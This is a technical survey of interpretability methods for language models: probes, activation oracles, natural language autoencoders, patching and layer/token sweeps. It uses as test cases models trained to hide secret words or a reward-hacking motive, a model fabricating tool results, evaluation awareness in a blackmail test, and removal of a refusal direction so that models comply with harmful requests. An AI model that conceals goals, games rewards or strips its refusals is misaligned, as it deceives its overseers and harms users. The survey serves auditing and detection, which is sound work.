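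All these checks guard against claiming that a model represents something when it doesn't. They are less useful for claims of absence. Using only simple, selective probes makes a positive result more convincing, but a negative result is weaker evidence because such probes miss more. A flexible probe's failure is stronger evidence of absence if the probe had enough training data. It still isn't conclusive, since in the recurrent networks a probe with hidden layers missed information that a differently built probe recovered.

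The choice of labels remains a problem for every kind of probe. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of the physical world with a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. This neuron could be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. A linear probe would predict distance from it imperfectly, even though the model represents distance in the form it needs.

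## Language-model readers given one layer or one token

Readers that are themselves language models may avoid some of the failures seen with the Othello board. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) notes that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could in principle find information that a model stores nonlinearly, which linear probes may miss. But NLAs take a lot of compute to run, because they write a description of up to about 500 tokens for every activation. Even at a single layer, reading every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers therefore usually give such readers one layer, and often one token, which brings back the risk of reading in the wrong place.

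### Training an activation oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original model's activations. The copy's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question in ordinary words, such as whether a film review is positive. After the copy's second layer, they add each activation v to the state h at its placeholder:

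h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations arrive at the same relative strength whichever layer they come from.

The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a passage and has to predict the words before or after it. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 are about instructions that an assistant received at the start of a conversation. The activations come in equal shares from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model.

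Some examples contain one activation and others contain a run of activations from neighbouring tokens, but all the activations in a prompt come from the same layer. An oracle of this kind can therefore receive activations from a whole text, but only from one layer.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

An NLA describes an activation without being given a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first have Claude summarise text snippets, focusing on what a language model would need to predict the next word. They then train the describing model to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructing model to turn the summary back into that activation.

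Both models then train together on new activations. The describing model writes several descriptions of an activation h and earns a higher reward when the reconstruction ĥ is closer to h. The measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many texts. It is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

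The final descriptions therefore miss 20 to 40% of the variance, more than enough to hide a weak feature like the truth coordinate in the earlier example.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer, because a question gives the oracle a cue to guess from. But the lack of a question is a disadvantage for claims of absence, because a description has limited space and need not mention the topic a researcher has in mind.

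### Secret words as a test

To find out how often such readers miss something, researchers need models known to hold specific information. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, called taboo models, each trained to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without writing it. Ordinary conversations made up 90% of the training data, to reduce the risk that narrow training would leave unusually obvious traces.

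The researchers told each model to reveal its secret word, and it gave a harmless reply. They then passed the activations to the oracle and asked it for the word. The oracle named it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads model internals. The models need the word to give suitable hints, so the oracle's failures don't mean that they lack it. The oracle may have failed to read the word from the activations it received, or those activations may not have contained it.

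The test also guards against *text inversion*, where a reader reconstructs the prompt from the activations and answers from that text. The prompt doesn't contain the word, so reconstructing the prompt doesn't reveal it.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained versions of four models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow", then applied natural language autoencoders trained on the original models. At tokens where the text was the same for all three words, the descriptions contained the version's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions and one of the other words at no more than 2.8%.

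### Moving a trained reader to another layer

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle at different depths without retraining it. On classification questions, it did well at the three depths used in training and at 33% and 66%, but much worse at 0% and 10%. They suggest that the early layers contain less of the relevant information and that their activations differ too much from those the oracle trained on. The test can't separate the two effects, so a failed reading from a very early layer is weak evidence about the model.

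The oracle also identified secrets less accurately when the activations came from 75% depth instead of 50%, both on the taboo models and on models concealing a user's gender or a hidden instruction. It had trained equally on both depths, so insufficient training on the later layer is unlikely to explain the drop.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar effect with an NLA trained only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. They applied it to taboo models at the token that opens the assistant's reply. A separate language model read each description and made three guesses at the secret word. For the words "snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag", the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24.

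The NLA did better on those early layers even though it had never trained on them, so the layer it was trained on is unlikely to be the only explanation for the result. Using the NLA only at its intended layer would miss some secrets that it could reveal from another. But Bazzani and Mossing list only six of their 20 taboo models as showing this pattern, which is too few to conclude that early layers are better in general.

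In another experiment, they derived a direction for each of 58 concepts by comparing pairs of passages. They added a concept's direction to the model's state at layer 12, at every token and at several strengths, and let the remaining layers run. The NLA mentioned the concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24. The choice of token doesn't explain this difference, because every token had received the concept.

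### Giving an NLA 28 layers

Bazzani and Mossing then trained an NLA that receives 28 vectors, the states after layers 8 to 35 at one token. It did better than the single-layer version on the six secret words and the injected concepts, and about as well or better on their other tests.

They caution that the improvement on injected concepts is unsurprising, because the concepts are injected at layer 12. The new NLA reads that layer directly, while the old one reads only what remains of the concept twelve layers later. The experiment shows that a reader given more layers can find something concentrated at an earlier layer, but not how often models concentrate useful information there on their own. The secret words are better evidence of this, since nobody chose the layer at which the models represent them.

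A wider input doesn't guarantee that the NLA will report everything in it. The reconstructing model still has to recover only layer 24, so training doesn't reward the describing model for mentioning information from layer 10 unless it helps with that task. Bazzani and Mossing raise this as a possible reason for missing information. They also tried two ways of making the NLA reconstruct layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, but neither brought a clear benefit.

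### Training readers on different layers

Training a separate reader for each layer gives a fairer comparison. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on different layers of Qwen3-8B and compared them on tests that include taboo models, hidden numbers and a model's reasons for changing its mind. The oracle trained on layer 22, 62% of the way through the model, performed best. On a scale corrected for guessing, it scored 0.025 higher than one trained on layer 18.

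Giving an oracle five adjacent layers, 21 to 25, improved performance further, with a reported gain of 0.05. The benefit was largest on tasks that involve finding how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. The experiment doesn't show whether the neighbouring layers held extra information or whether five similar versions of the same information were easier to read than one.

These gains are modest. The largest single improvement came from replacing a set of training questions with better ones, which raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Feeding in more layers also lengthens the oracle's prompt and slows training, and Bauer and colleagues say a single layer at about 65% depth can give most of the benefit. They list oracles that receive every layer and every token as a direction for future work.

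The layer that performs best on average over many tasks can still be a poor choice for one of them. Karvonen and colleagues got better results on secrets at 50% depth than at 75%, and Bazzani and Mossing's NLA read six words better from layers well before 62% depth. A researcher who used layer 22 because it performed best overall could miss one of those words.

### A hidden motive that one layer revealed

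Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encountered the same problem while investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

The researchers trained one NLA just before the middle of the model, at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Its descriptions mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the invented study. Descriptions from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models, although they often mentioned individual biases.

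Someone reading only the later layer could have found the model's preference for chocolate but missed the reason for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the choice of layer matters, and note that the earlier work had also found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. Their standard NLAs for three Claude models all read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

Their rhyme experiments gave similar evidence. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an NLA's description of the newline in the carrot couplet, then turned the edited text back into an activation. Replacing the original activation with this one did not change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6. The same procedure consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, whose NLA was trained on the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning. The two models differ in other ways, so the layer may not be the only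 reason for the different results.

In Opus 4.6, a gentler intervention did work about half the time. The researchers took the difference between the activations for the edited and original descriptions and added it to the model's state. The NLA had therefore found something that influences the rhyme, even if the NLA's layer was not the best place to make the replacement.

### One activation or the whole text

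The best number of tokens also depends on the information being sought. Karvonen and colleagues compared giving the oracle every token of the text with giving it one token chosen for each task. The full text worked better on every test except taboo, where the single token at the start of the assistant's turn worked noticeably better. An oracle trained only on questions about an assistant's instructions scored 4.4% with the full text and 21.6% with that token alone.

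For the user's gender, reading the last ten tokens instead of the full text raised accuracy from 97.0% to 99.5%. Karvonen and colleagues recommend the full text as a default because someone auditing an unfamiliar model has no known answers to help them choose a token. But on taboo, this default would miss words that the same oracle could find from one token.

Other information builds up over many tokens. In one of Bauer and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and the oracle had to explain why. Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the final token's activation, and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B, given the full text and the same question, scored about as well as the oracle did with 20 tokens and worse than the oracle did with 50.

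A researcher who tested only the final token could have concluded that the activations contain almost no information about why the model changes course. Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles invent fewer details when they receive more activations, and that the relationship is roughly linear.

However, more activations also make text inversion easier. With 50, an oracle may recover much of the recent reasoning and work out the answer from that text alone. In one early run, a model that Bauer and colleagues trained on the text instead of the activations performed similarly to the oracle, though they are too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence. The gain from 1.26 to 2.10 therefore shows that the longer input is more useful, but not that all the additional information is about the model's unspoken reasoning.

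One of their tests controls for this better. It feeds activations from the same words in different contexts to the oracle and checks whether the oracle's answers change appropriately. An oracle that merely recovers those words would give the same answer each time.

Giving an NLA activations from several tokens can lead it to copy the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. The longest word-for-word match between its descriptions and the source averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. The 12-token version was better at identifying the historical period of a book, but was not clearly better on the other tests.

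### What happens when a reader averages tokens

Averaging is a cheaper way to cover a long text, because the reader needs to describe only one vector for each stretch of tokens. If hᵢ is the state at token i, the average over a window of w tokens is

average = (1/w) Σᵢ hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖.

Dividing by ‖hᵢ‖ gives every token the same weight. Bazzani and Mossing tried this on the secret words of taboo models and on signs of fabrication. Descriptions of taboo models mention the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, so recovery of the word fell steadily as the window widened. The pattern was different for signs of fabrication.

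The fabrication test used clerical tasks that Qwen3-8B could not complete, such as looking up a record with a broken tool. It included only cases in which the model reliably invented the missing information without admitting it. Another language model judged whether the NLA's descriptions indicated an invention, for instance by calling the records "mock". On honest transcripts, the judge wrongly found such signs about 1% of the time.

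These signs were about equally likely at any token of the invented passage. Widening the window therefore helped until the window extended beyond the passage, and then it hurt. Results varied greatly between training runs, so Bazzani and Mossing do not use this test to compare types of NLA.

A short calculation shows why the two cases differ. Suppose every state has length 1 and a signal, wherever it is present, contributes a component of length 0.3 in a fixed direction. The remainder of each state is at right angles to the signal and to the remainders at other tokens. At one token with the signal, the remainder has length √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954, so the signal is 0.3/0.954 = 0.31 times as long as the remainder.

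If only one of 16 tokens carries the signal, averaging reduces the signal's length to 0.3/16 = 0.019. The unrelated parts partly cancel, but their average still has length 0.249, so the signal is 0.08 times as long as the rest. If all 16 tokens carry the signal, its length stays at 0.3 while the rest shrinks to 0.954/4 = 0.238, and the ratio rises to 1.26.

| Tokens in the window | Signal at one token | Signal throughout a 16-token passage |
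|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 1.26 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 256 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The table gives the length of the signal relative to everything else in the average, assuming the window covers as much of the passage as it can. The signal from a secret word readable at one token soon becomes faint as the window widens. The signal from the longer passage is strongest when the window is the same length as the passage, and a 256-token average is no better than a single token from the passage. Real activations share some directions across tokens, so their unrelated parts cancel less completely than in this example.

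Training on averages can reduce the problem. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that received one token in 75% of examples and averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens in the rest. On averages over wide windows, it recovered more secret words and injected concepts than an NLA trained only on single tokens. Some of the earlier misses therefore occurred because the reader had not been trained on averages, not because the signal was completely lost.

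Another version of the NLA uses a weighted average and learns how much weight to give each earlier token. The weights can favour a few relevant tokens, so a single strong signal doesn't have to fade in the same way. This version identified a book's historical period better than the version with 28 layers and performed about equally well on the other tests.

### Mathematical reasoning at the last token

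Torrielli and colleagues note that earlier research on unspoken mathematical reasoning applied NLAs only at the final position before the answer. The model has to produce the answer from that position, but the intermediate steps may be at other tokens, just as John Lennon was easier to find at "Imagine" than at the end of the question about his spouse. If the NLA reads a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the answer may also not have formed yet at the final position.

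Bazzani and Mossing used a similar test on 4,913 competition problems. They told Qwen3-8B to answer without writing out any working, and read layer 24 at the colon after "Answer". The NLA wrote five descriptions for each problem. Another language model judged whether any of them mentioned a technique that Qwen3-8B could plausibly have used, such as a particular formula for the roots of an equation.

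A success here is weaker evidence than finding a secret word. The state may reveal what kind of problem the model is solving, and the NLA could then name a suitable technique even if the model guessed or used a different one. The judge is given the problem and the answers, but no record of the actual calculation.

A failure is also ambiguous, because the result depends on how long the NLA has trained. Its score on these problems rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, while its reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions lost information about mathematical techniques as they gained details that help more with reconstruction. The target model and the site stayed the same, so a technique missing from the descriptions could still be present in the activations.

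Recovery of secret words, by contrast, improved for most of training. The choice of when to stop training would therefore favour one kind of information over the other, even with the layer and token fixed.

### Choosing tokens before reading them

An NLA that reads only a few randomly chosen tokens can miss a short-lived signal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to 50 random tokens of each response to see whether Claude recognised that it was in a test. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions indicated it. In one test, where Claude could blackmail an engineer, this method found awareness less often than Claude expressed it in its written reasoning.

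Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small part of the response in which Claude mentioned the test. Suppose that awareness is readable at 30 of 3,000 tokens, or 1%. A random sample of 50 tokens would then miss all 30 about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). They also found that descriptions of tokens next to the written mention showed no awareness, so sampling more tokens nearby might not have been enough.

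Torrielli and colleagues looked for better ways to choose which tokens to read. They applied NLAs to every token in four collections of conversations, producing 4.7 million descriptions, and had a language model judge which descriptions concerned the threat an auditor would be looking for. The threats included secret words, lies and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in a text to divert a model from its task.

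They then trained a simple classifier that uses a token's position and its part of the conversation, such as the user's message or the start of the reply, to predict whether the token is useful. The table shows how often an auditor who reads 5% of the tokens finds at least one relevant description, as a share of how often an auditor who reads all of them does.

| Collection | Chosen by conversation structure | Chosen at random |
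|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a text | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Attempts to obtain an access code | 100% | 100% |

For conversations in which models lied, the classifier retained 81.3%, because evidence of the lie was spread throughout the conversation. In the access-code collection, 68 to 86% of descriptions were relevant, so almost any choice would have succeeded.

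Measurements taken from the model itself were often less helpful. Torrielli and colleagues tested 13 of them, including how uncertain the model was about the next word and how concentrated its activation was in a few coordinates. Relevant descriptions were rare in ten combinations of model and collection. In seven of these, the token ranked first by the best single measurement never gave a relevant description. Several measurements picked out tokens at which a few coordinates are very large regardless of the text, often including the first token of the text. A reader given only the most unusual activation could therefore find nothing relevant in any of the conversations.

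The classifier learned from descriptions that Torrielli and colleagues had already generated and judged. Each collection places the threat in a similar part of every conversation, so the classifier may choose poorly when a threat appears somewhere new. The conversations were also short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, and the NLAs read only one layer.

The results for secret words show that a weak reading at one token doesn't rule out a whole layer, because the word may be readable from the same layer at another token. All the NLAs in this study read about two-thirds of the way through their models, and they named "moon", "ship" or "snow" at 14 to 27% of positions. Bazzani and Mossing had found that early layers worked better for these same words at the start of the reply. The models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable.

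Requiring several tokens to agree can hide information that appears at only one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so they give those claims more weight. But when Opus 4.6 misreported a number that a tool had returned, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the token with the wrong number. A rule that accepted only repeated claims could have discarded that mention.

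Torrielli and colleagues tested reading only 5% of the tokens. On secret words, this achieved 95.8% of the success of reading every token when one relevant description was required, but only 56.8% when three were required.

Requiring repeated answers about the same activation to agree similarly leaves many cases without an accepted answer. On taboo models, Bauer and colleagues' oracle gave the right word 46.6% of the time from a single token. When they accepted a word only if at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. The oracle therefore gave an accepted, correct word in about 18% of all cases. It would be wrong to take any of the remaining cases as evidence that the model held no secret, because every taboo model has one.

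## How to sweep layers, tokens and components

A researcher who tests a reader on taboo models knows that there is a word to find, and can keep changing the layer or token until the reader finds it. With an unfamiliar model, nobody knows in advance which site to try. A sweep replaces the guess with a stated range of sites. A workable procedure is:

1. Fix the property and the labels for it.
2. Choose a set of token roles, such as "last subject token", and find the token that plays each role in every prompt.
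3. List the sites, meaning every combination of layer, token role and component.
4. Run a cheap reader at all of them.
5. Intervene at the sites where the reader succeeded, and at some where it failed.
6. Combine sites, in case the information is spread over several.

Step 5 includes sites where the reader failed, because patching can reveal a site that a linear probe missed. A patch replaces the whole activation, regardless of which directions carry the information.

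### Labels and token roles

A sweep uses the same labels at every site, so it repeats any mistake in them. Li and colleagues' linear probes for black and white discs failed at every layer of Othello-GPT, and probing more sites with the same labels would not have helped. The same problem arises in linguistics, where rival theories label the same sentence differently. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) examines how the choice of theory affects probing results. Trying a second set of labels takes little extra compute, because the researcher can store the activations once and train new probes on them.

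Absolute position is a poor way to choose tokens because the eighth token may be "key" in one prompt and "drawer" in another, so a probe for position 8 would learn from a mixture of unrelated states. Counting back from the end also fails if chat templates differ. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures how closely states align with a refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B, but at the token four places before the last in Llama-3.1-8B.

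In a multiple-choice question, the relevant token may be the letter of the correct option, whose position changes from question to question. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate information and mechanisms in language models, therefore allows a method to use a token selected separately for each prompt. The list of token roles should also include tokens that nobody expects to matter, such as punctuation and the first token.

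### The cost of 2,160 sites

Replacing the 20 tokens in the earlier grid with 20 token roles still leaves 2,160 sites across 36 layers and three components. The table compares three ways to cover these sites with 100 pairs of prompts, where the two prompts in each pair differ in the property of interest.

| Method | Passes through the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe at each site | 200 forward | where the probe can decode the property |
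| Patch each site | 216,200 forward | where swapping the activation changes the output |
| Attribution patching | 200 forward, 100 backward | an estimate of what every patch would do |

Probes take little compute because a single forward pass produces the activations at all sites. They usually need more than 200 labelled prompts, but even 5,000 prompts take only 5,000 passes. If each activation has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, storing the activations from all 2,160 sites takes 17.7 megabytes per prompt, or about 88 gigabytes for 5,000 prompts. With so many probes, some will score well by luck, so a hit has to meet a stricter standard than it would with a single probe.

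Patching needs a new run for every site and every pair, in addition to the 200 runs that supply the original activations. At 20 runs per second, the 216,000 patched runs take three hours. A patch at layer 30, for example, doesn't change earlier layers, so reusing the stored results for the layers before each patch roughly halves the time.

Patching every site is therefore feasible on this grid, but not on a much finer one. If each MLP has 12,000 neurons, the same layers and roles contain 8.64 million neuron sites, and patching them all would take five days for a single pair. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron sites in Chinchilla 70B for a 1,024-token prompt.

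### Estimating all patches at once

Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with a linear estimate. Let a be the activation at some site and L a measure of the behaviour, such as the log probability of the right answer. The estimated effect of replacing the clean activation with the one from the other prompt is

estimate = (a_other − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a,

where the gradient ∂L/∂a comes from the clean run. It is the rate at which L changes with each coordinate of a. The two forward passes supply both activations at every site, and one backward pass supplies every gradient.

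Kramár and colleagues rank the sites by their estimates, then actually patch the highest-ranked ones. This exposes false positives, but false negatives go undetected because they rank too low to be patched. They found two causes of these false negatives.

One cause is saturated attention. When only one token's score varies, the attention weight on that token is a sigmoid function of the score, which is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 8 in the clean run and −2 in the other. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 8 is 0.000335, so the linear estimate of the change is −10 × 0.000335 = −0.003, about 260 times too small.

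Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights with the changed query or key (the vectors a head uses to compute its attention scores) and applying the linear estimate only to the computation after that step. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later components that have the opposite effect. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the true total is 0.1. If the linear approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, a hundredth of the true total.

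The correction blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes an estimate each time, and averages the absolute values. In a 36-layer model where a single later layer carries the whole indirect effect, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 1, and the average across all layers is about 0.03. This is still below the true 0.1 but thirty times the uncorrected estimate, which may be enough to move the component into the group that gets a real patch. The correction requires one backward pass per layer.

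In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives, and the corrections made it miss fewer of them. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text snippets, where a patch changes much more than one fact. The correction for cancellation helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

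Averaging can hide a component even when the measurement is exact. Kramár and colleagues observed some components that mattered only for one particular name, and such a component has a small average effect.

### How large a missed effect could be

The corrected method can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also estimate an upper limit on the effects it may have missed. They set aside the 1,024 highest-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest. They estimate each remaining component's own effect as the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't.

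A t-test then assumes that this effect is at least θ, and rejects the assumption if the data make it implausible. The bound is the smallest θ that the test can reject for every remaining component, at a confidence level such as 99%. Unlike in the usual t-test, a significant result here is evidence that any effect is small. Using more random subsets tightens the bound, unless one of the remaining components really does have a large effect.

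The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, and it covers only individual components. Five attention heads that each hold a full copy of some information could all look unimportant, because patching any one of them changes nothing. If each subset contains 1% of the components, all five appear together on average only once in ten billion draws.

### When to use a real patch

Kramár and colleagues tested a linear estimate on attention components and single neurons, where a patch makes a small change. They are less sure that it works for whole layers or residual-stream states, and suggest ordinary patching for these. The grid of 2,160 sites is small enough for ordinary patching.

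A compromise is to take gradients at several points between the two activations, a method called integrated gradients. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slopes at scores of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 gives an estimate of −0.89, close to the true −0.88. Mueller and colleagues used five points and found that this version of attribution patching was the best on average at locating circuits, which are the sets of connected components behind a behaviour. Their tests scored the connections between components, as path patching does, rather than the components alone.

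Surprisingly, exact patching of each connection did not always score best. Mueller and colleagues measured how far circuits of various sizes deviate from the full model, with 0 as a perfect score. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where integrated gradients scored 0.02. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests one connection at a time, so its results may not predict what happens when several change together.

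*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later entries to the benchmark improved on these results by averaging the scores of several methods and by discarding connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. No method was best on every measure.

### A small sweep from start to finish

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran a compact search of this kind on 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer l and each template token i after the instruction, they computed

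r(i, l) = average state for harmful instructions − average state for harmless ones.

Thirty-two layers and five template tokens give 160 candidate directions. They chose among these by trying each one as an intervention on 32 further instructions of each kind, rather than by how well it separates the two groups. A good candidate had to stop refusals when removed, cause refusals when added, and otherwise change the model's behaviour little.

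They then tested the best candidate on new instructions. Removing it from the residual stream at every layer and token made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With it added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga. New instructions matter because the best of 160 candidates will look slightly better on the data used to choose it than it really is.

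The sweep also took its candidates only from template tokens, so it excluded the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues later found harmfulness represented more clearly than refusal. And it selected for control over refusal, so it would have passed over a direction that represents harm without triggering a refusal.

A sweep that keeps only its best result can make other working directions seem absent. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of tasks the model can't do. The directions differed by category, and removing directions left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) describes other work that found families of directions that can control refusal.

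### Searching for the right directions

Arditi and colleagues needed only averages to find a direction, because harmful and harmless instructions form two clear groups. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns directions from their effect on the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a learned coordinate system, so a patch can replace one property without changing the rest of the state.

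Suppose a model reads "Vienna is in" and the researcher wants to find the country. The other prompt is "I love Paris". Let h be the state at the last token of "Vienna" and h′ the state at "Paris". DAS replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh),

where the rows of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The formula swaps the part of the state that lies along these directions. For example, if h = (3, 1), h′ = (−5, −1) and R = (0, 1), the new state is (3, −1). Training adjusts R until the model completes the first prompt with "France". The model's own weights stay fixed.

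The usual score is the share of prompt pairs on which the swap produces the predicted output. This score doesn't depend on variance, so DAS can find a weak feature beside a strong one. Gradient descent also avoids testing possible subspaces one by one, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes can take a great deal of computation. The original method still required a manual search for the number of directions, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced with a learned mask.

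A high score does not guarantee that the directions represent the intended property. In the original experiments, DAS perfectly located a representation of whether one word's meaning entails another's, but that representation could be split into parts that encode the identities of the two words.

DAS takes too much compute for a first pass. It searches for directions at one site at a time, and if each search takes 1,000 training steps with 16 prompt pairs per step, covering 2,160 sites requires about 35 million patched runs. It is better suited to sites already identified by probing or patching, or to those where a negative result would matter most.

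### Learning which tokens to use

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this search by training a second transformer, which receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's states on both prompts. For one chosen layer, this transformer selects which tokens to pair and constructs the subspace to swap, which has 128 of 4,096 dimensions in the main experiments. The researcher still has to repeat the search for each layer.

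The test of HyperDAS used Llama 3 8B and questions about the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. The score averages how often a swap changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves other attributes alone. HyperDAS scored 84.7, compared with 76.0 for a version of DAS that always uses the last token of the entity's name. HyperDAS selected more than one token 53% of the time, and training it took about 2.4 times as much compute as training that version of DAS.

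In the middle layers, it mostly selected tokens of the entity's name. In deep layers, it often inserted the new attribute at syntax tokens, such as the opening bracket of a structured text. Sun and colleagues say nobody had known that these tokens store attributes.

At every depth examined, HyperDAS took the attribute from the entity's name in one prompt. It used the syntax tokens only to insert the attribute into the other prompt. This shows that later computation can use an attribute inserted at those tokens, but not that the model normally stores one there.

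Sun and colleagues also trained a version that must treat both prompts alike, reasoning that a concept should be read and changed in the same place. It scored 76.9, barely above the fixed-token baseline. Much of the unconstrained version's advantage may therefore come from finding effective places to intervene rather than finding where the model holds the attribute. They acknowledge that such a flexible method can steer the model instead of revealing its workings, and they took several precautions, such as hiding the queried attribute from the search.

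### What a benchmark found about locating variables

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways to choose what to swap within a state. In one test, they used multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. They tried swaps at the last token and at the letter of the correct option, in every layer, and counted how often a swap had the predicted effect. The table shows the results in Qwen-2.5 0.5B for the variable that holds the answer.

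| What the method swaps | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 35% | 99% |
| Selected principal components | 22% | 76% |
| Selected coordinates | 46% | 94% |
| Directions learned by DAS | 86% | 95% |

Even swapping the whole state works almost every time at the best layer, but it would succeed in only about a third of cases at a layer picked at random. DAS depends much less on the layer, because it can separate the answer from the information about its position in the list. The principal components did badly partly because there were only about 100 training examples.

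DAS gave the best results overall, as expected of the only method that learns its directions from the target variable. Sparse autoencoder latents were no better than ordinary coordinates, so a search restricted to these latents could miss a variable that DAS would find at the same site.

No method clearly located the "carry" in two-digit addition, the 1 that moves to the tens column in sums like 17 + 25. DAS reached 65% at its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B, and all results in Gemma-2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether these models lack this variable or represent it nonlinearly, as in Csordás and colleagues' recurrent networks. Mueller and colleagues also searched only the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt, so they would miss a carry at any token between them.

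Arad and colleagues report results for a more flexible search, a variant of DAS with a nonlinear step. In Llama-3.1, it raised the best-layer score for a city's country from 64% to 79% but left the score for the carry at 65%. They warn that highly expressive nonlinear methods can locate features that the model doesn't have, so a success on the carry would have needed extra checks. The failure makes a simple form of carry at these tokens somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out.

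### Readers that combine sites

A sweep that reads each site separately can miss information that is spread over several. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, give a probe access to all layers through a weighted sum,

h = γ Σ sₗ hₗ,

where hₗ is a token's state at layer l, γ is a scale, and the weights sₗ are positive and sum to one. The probe learns the weights during training. This adds only one number per layer, so there is little risk of overfitting. A large weight indicates that the probe relies on that layer.

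Tenney and colleagues also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The gain from each added layer shows what it contributes beyond the earlier ones. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains often came in layers 1 to 7, while the layer weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They explain that simple cues are enough for many examples, and only the harder ones need later layers. For some semantic relations the weights were nearly uniform, so no single layer was the obvious choice to read.

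Individual sentences can depart from the average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", a probe labelled "toronto" as a place at early layers and as an organisation, the sports team, only at later layers. Someone who read only an early layer would have concluded that the model had not recognised the team.

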